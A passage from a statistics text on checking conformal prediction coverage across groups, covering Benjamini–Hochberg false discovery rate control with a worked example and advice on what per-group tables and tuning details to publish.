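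A weaker standard for flagging bad groups is the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below 10% by sorting the p-values of the G groups and flagging the groups with the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1k/G. Suppose five of 20 groups have ten misses in 50 cases, which gives each a p-value of 2.45%. The limit for k = 5 is 2.5%, so the procedure flags all five, whereas the Bonferroni correction described earlier required 13 misses. In large samples, the 10% bound holds for coverage even if the groups overlap, as long as the list is finite and no group is vanishingly small. But some flags will probably be false, and the procedure doesn't identify which.

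### What to publish

A worst-group score should come with a table of the number of cases, the number of misses and an exact interval for every group. The verdicts for λ = 0.1 could be recalculated here only because Angelopoulos and colleagues published the count and coverage of each stratum. Readers can merge published groups but cannot split them, so the table should divide the cases as finely as is practical, even if some strata are too small to support a conclusion.

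The analyst should also state when the groups were fixed, how many groupings and settings were tried, and which groups were left out. The settings include δ, the embedding and the number of directions for worst-slab coverage, and the window length for online monitoring. If the developers tuned or calibrated the method on similar groups, the analyst should note this in the table and show at least one other grouping beside it. The table should also include average set size and the share of empty sets.

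In detailed tables, readers may mistake noise in small groups for undercoverage. In medical data, a cell with only a few patients may also identify them, so a hospital may have to merge some cells before publication. It can limit the resulting loss of information by choosing which cells to merge without looking at their coverage and by listing the merged cells.
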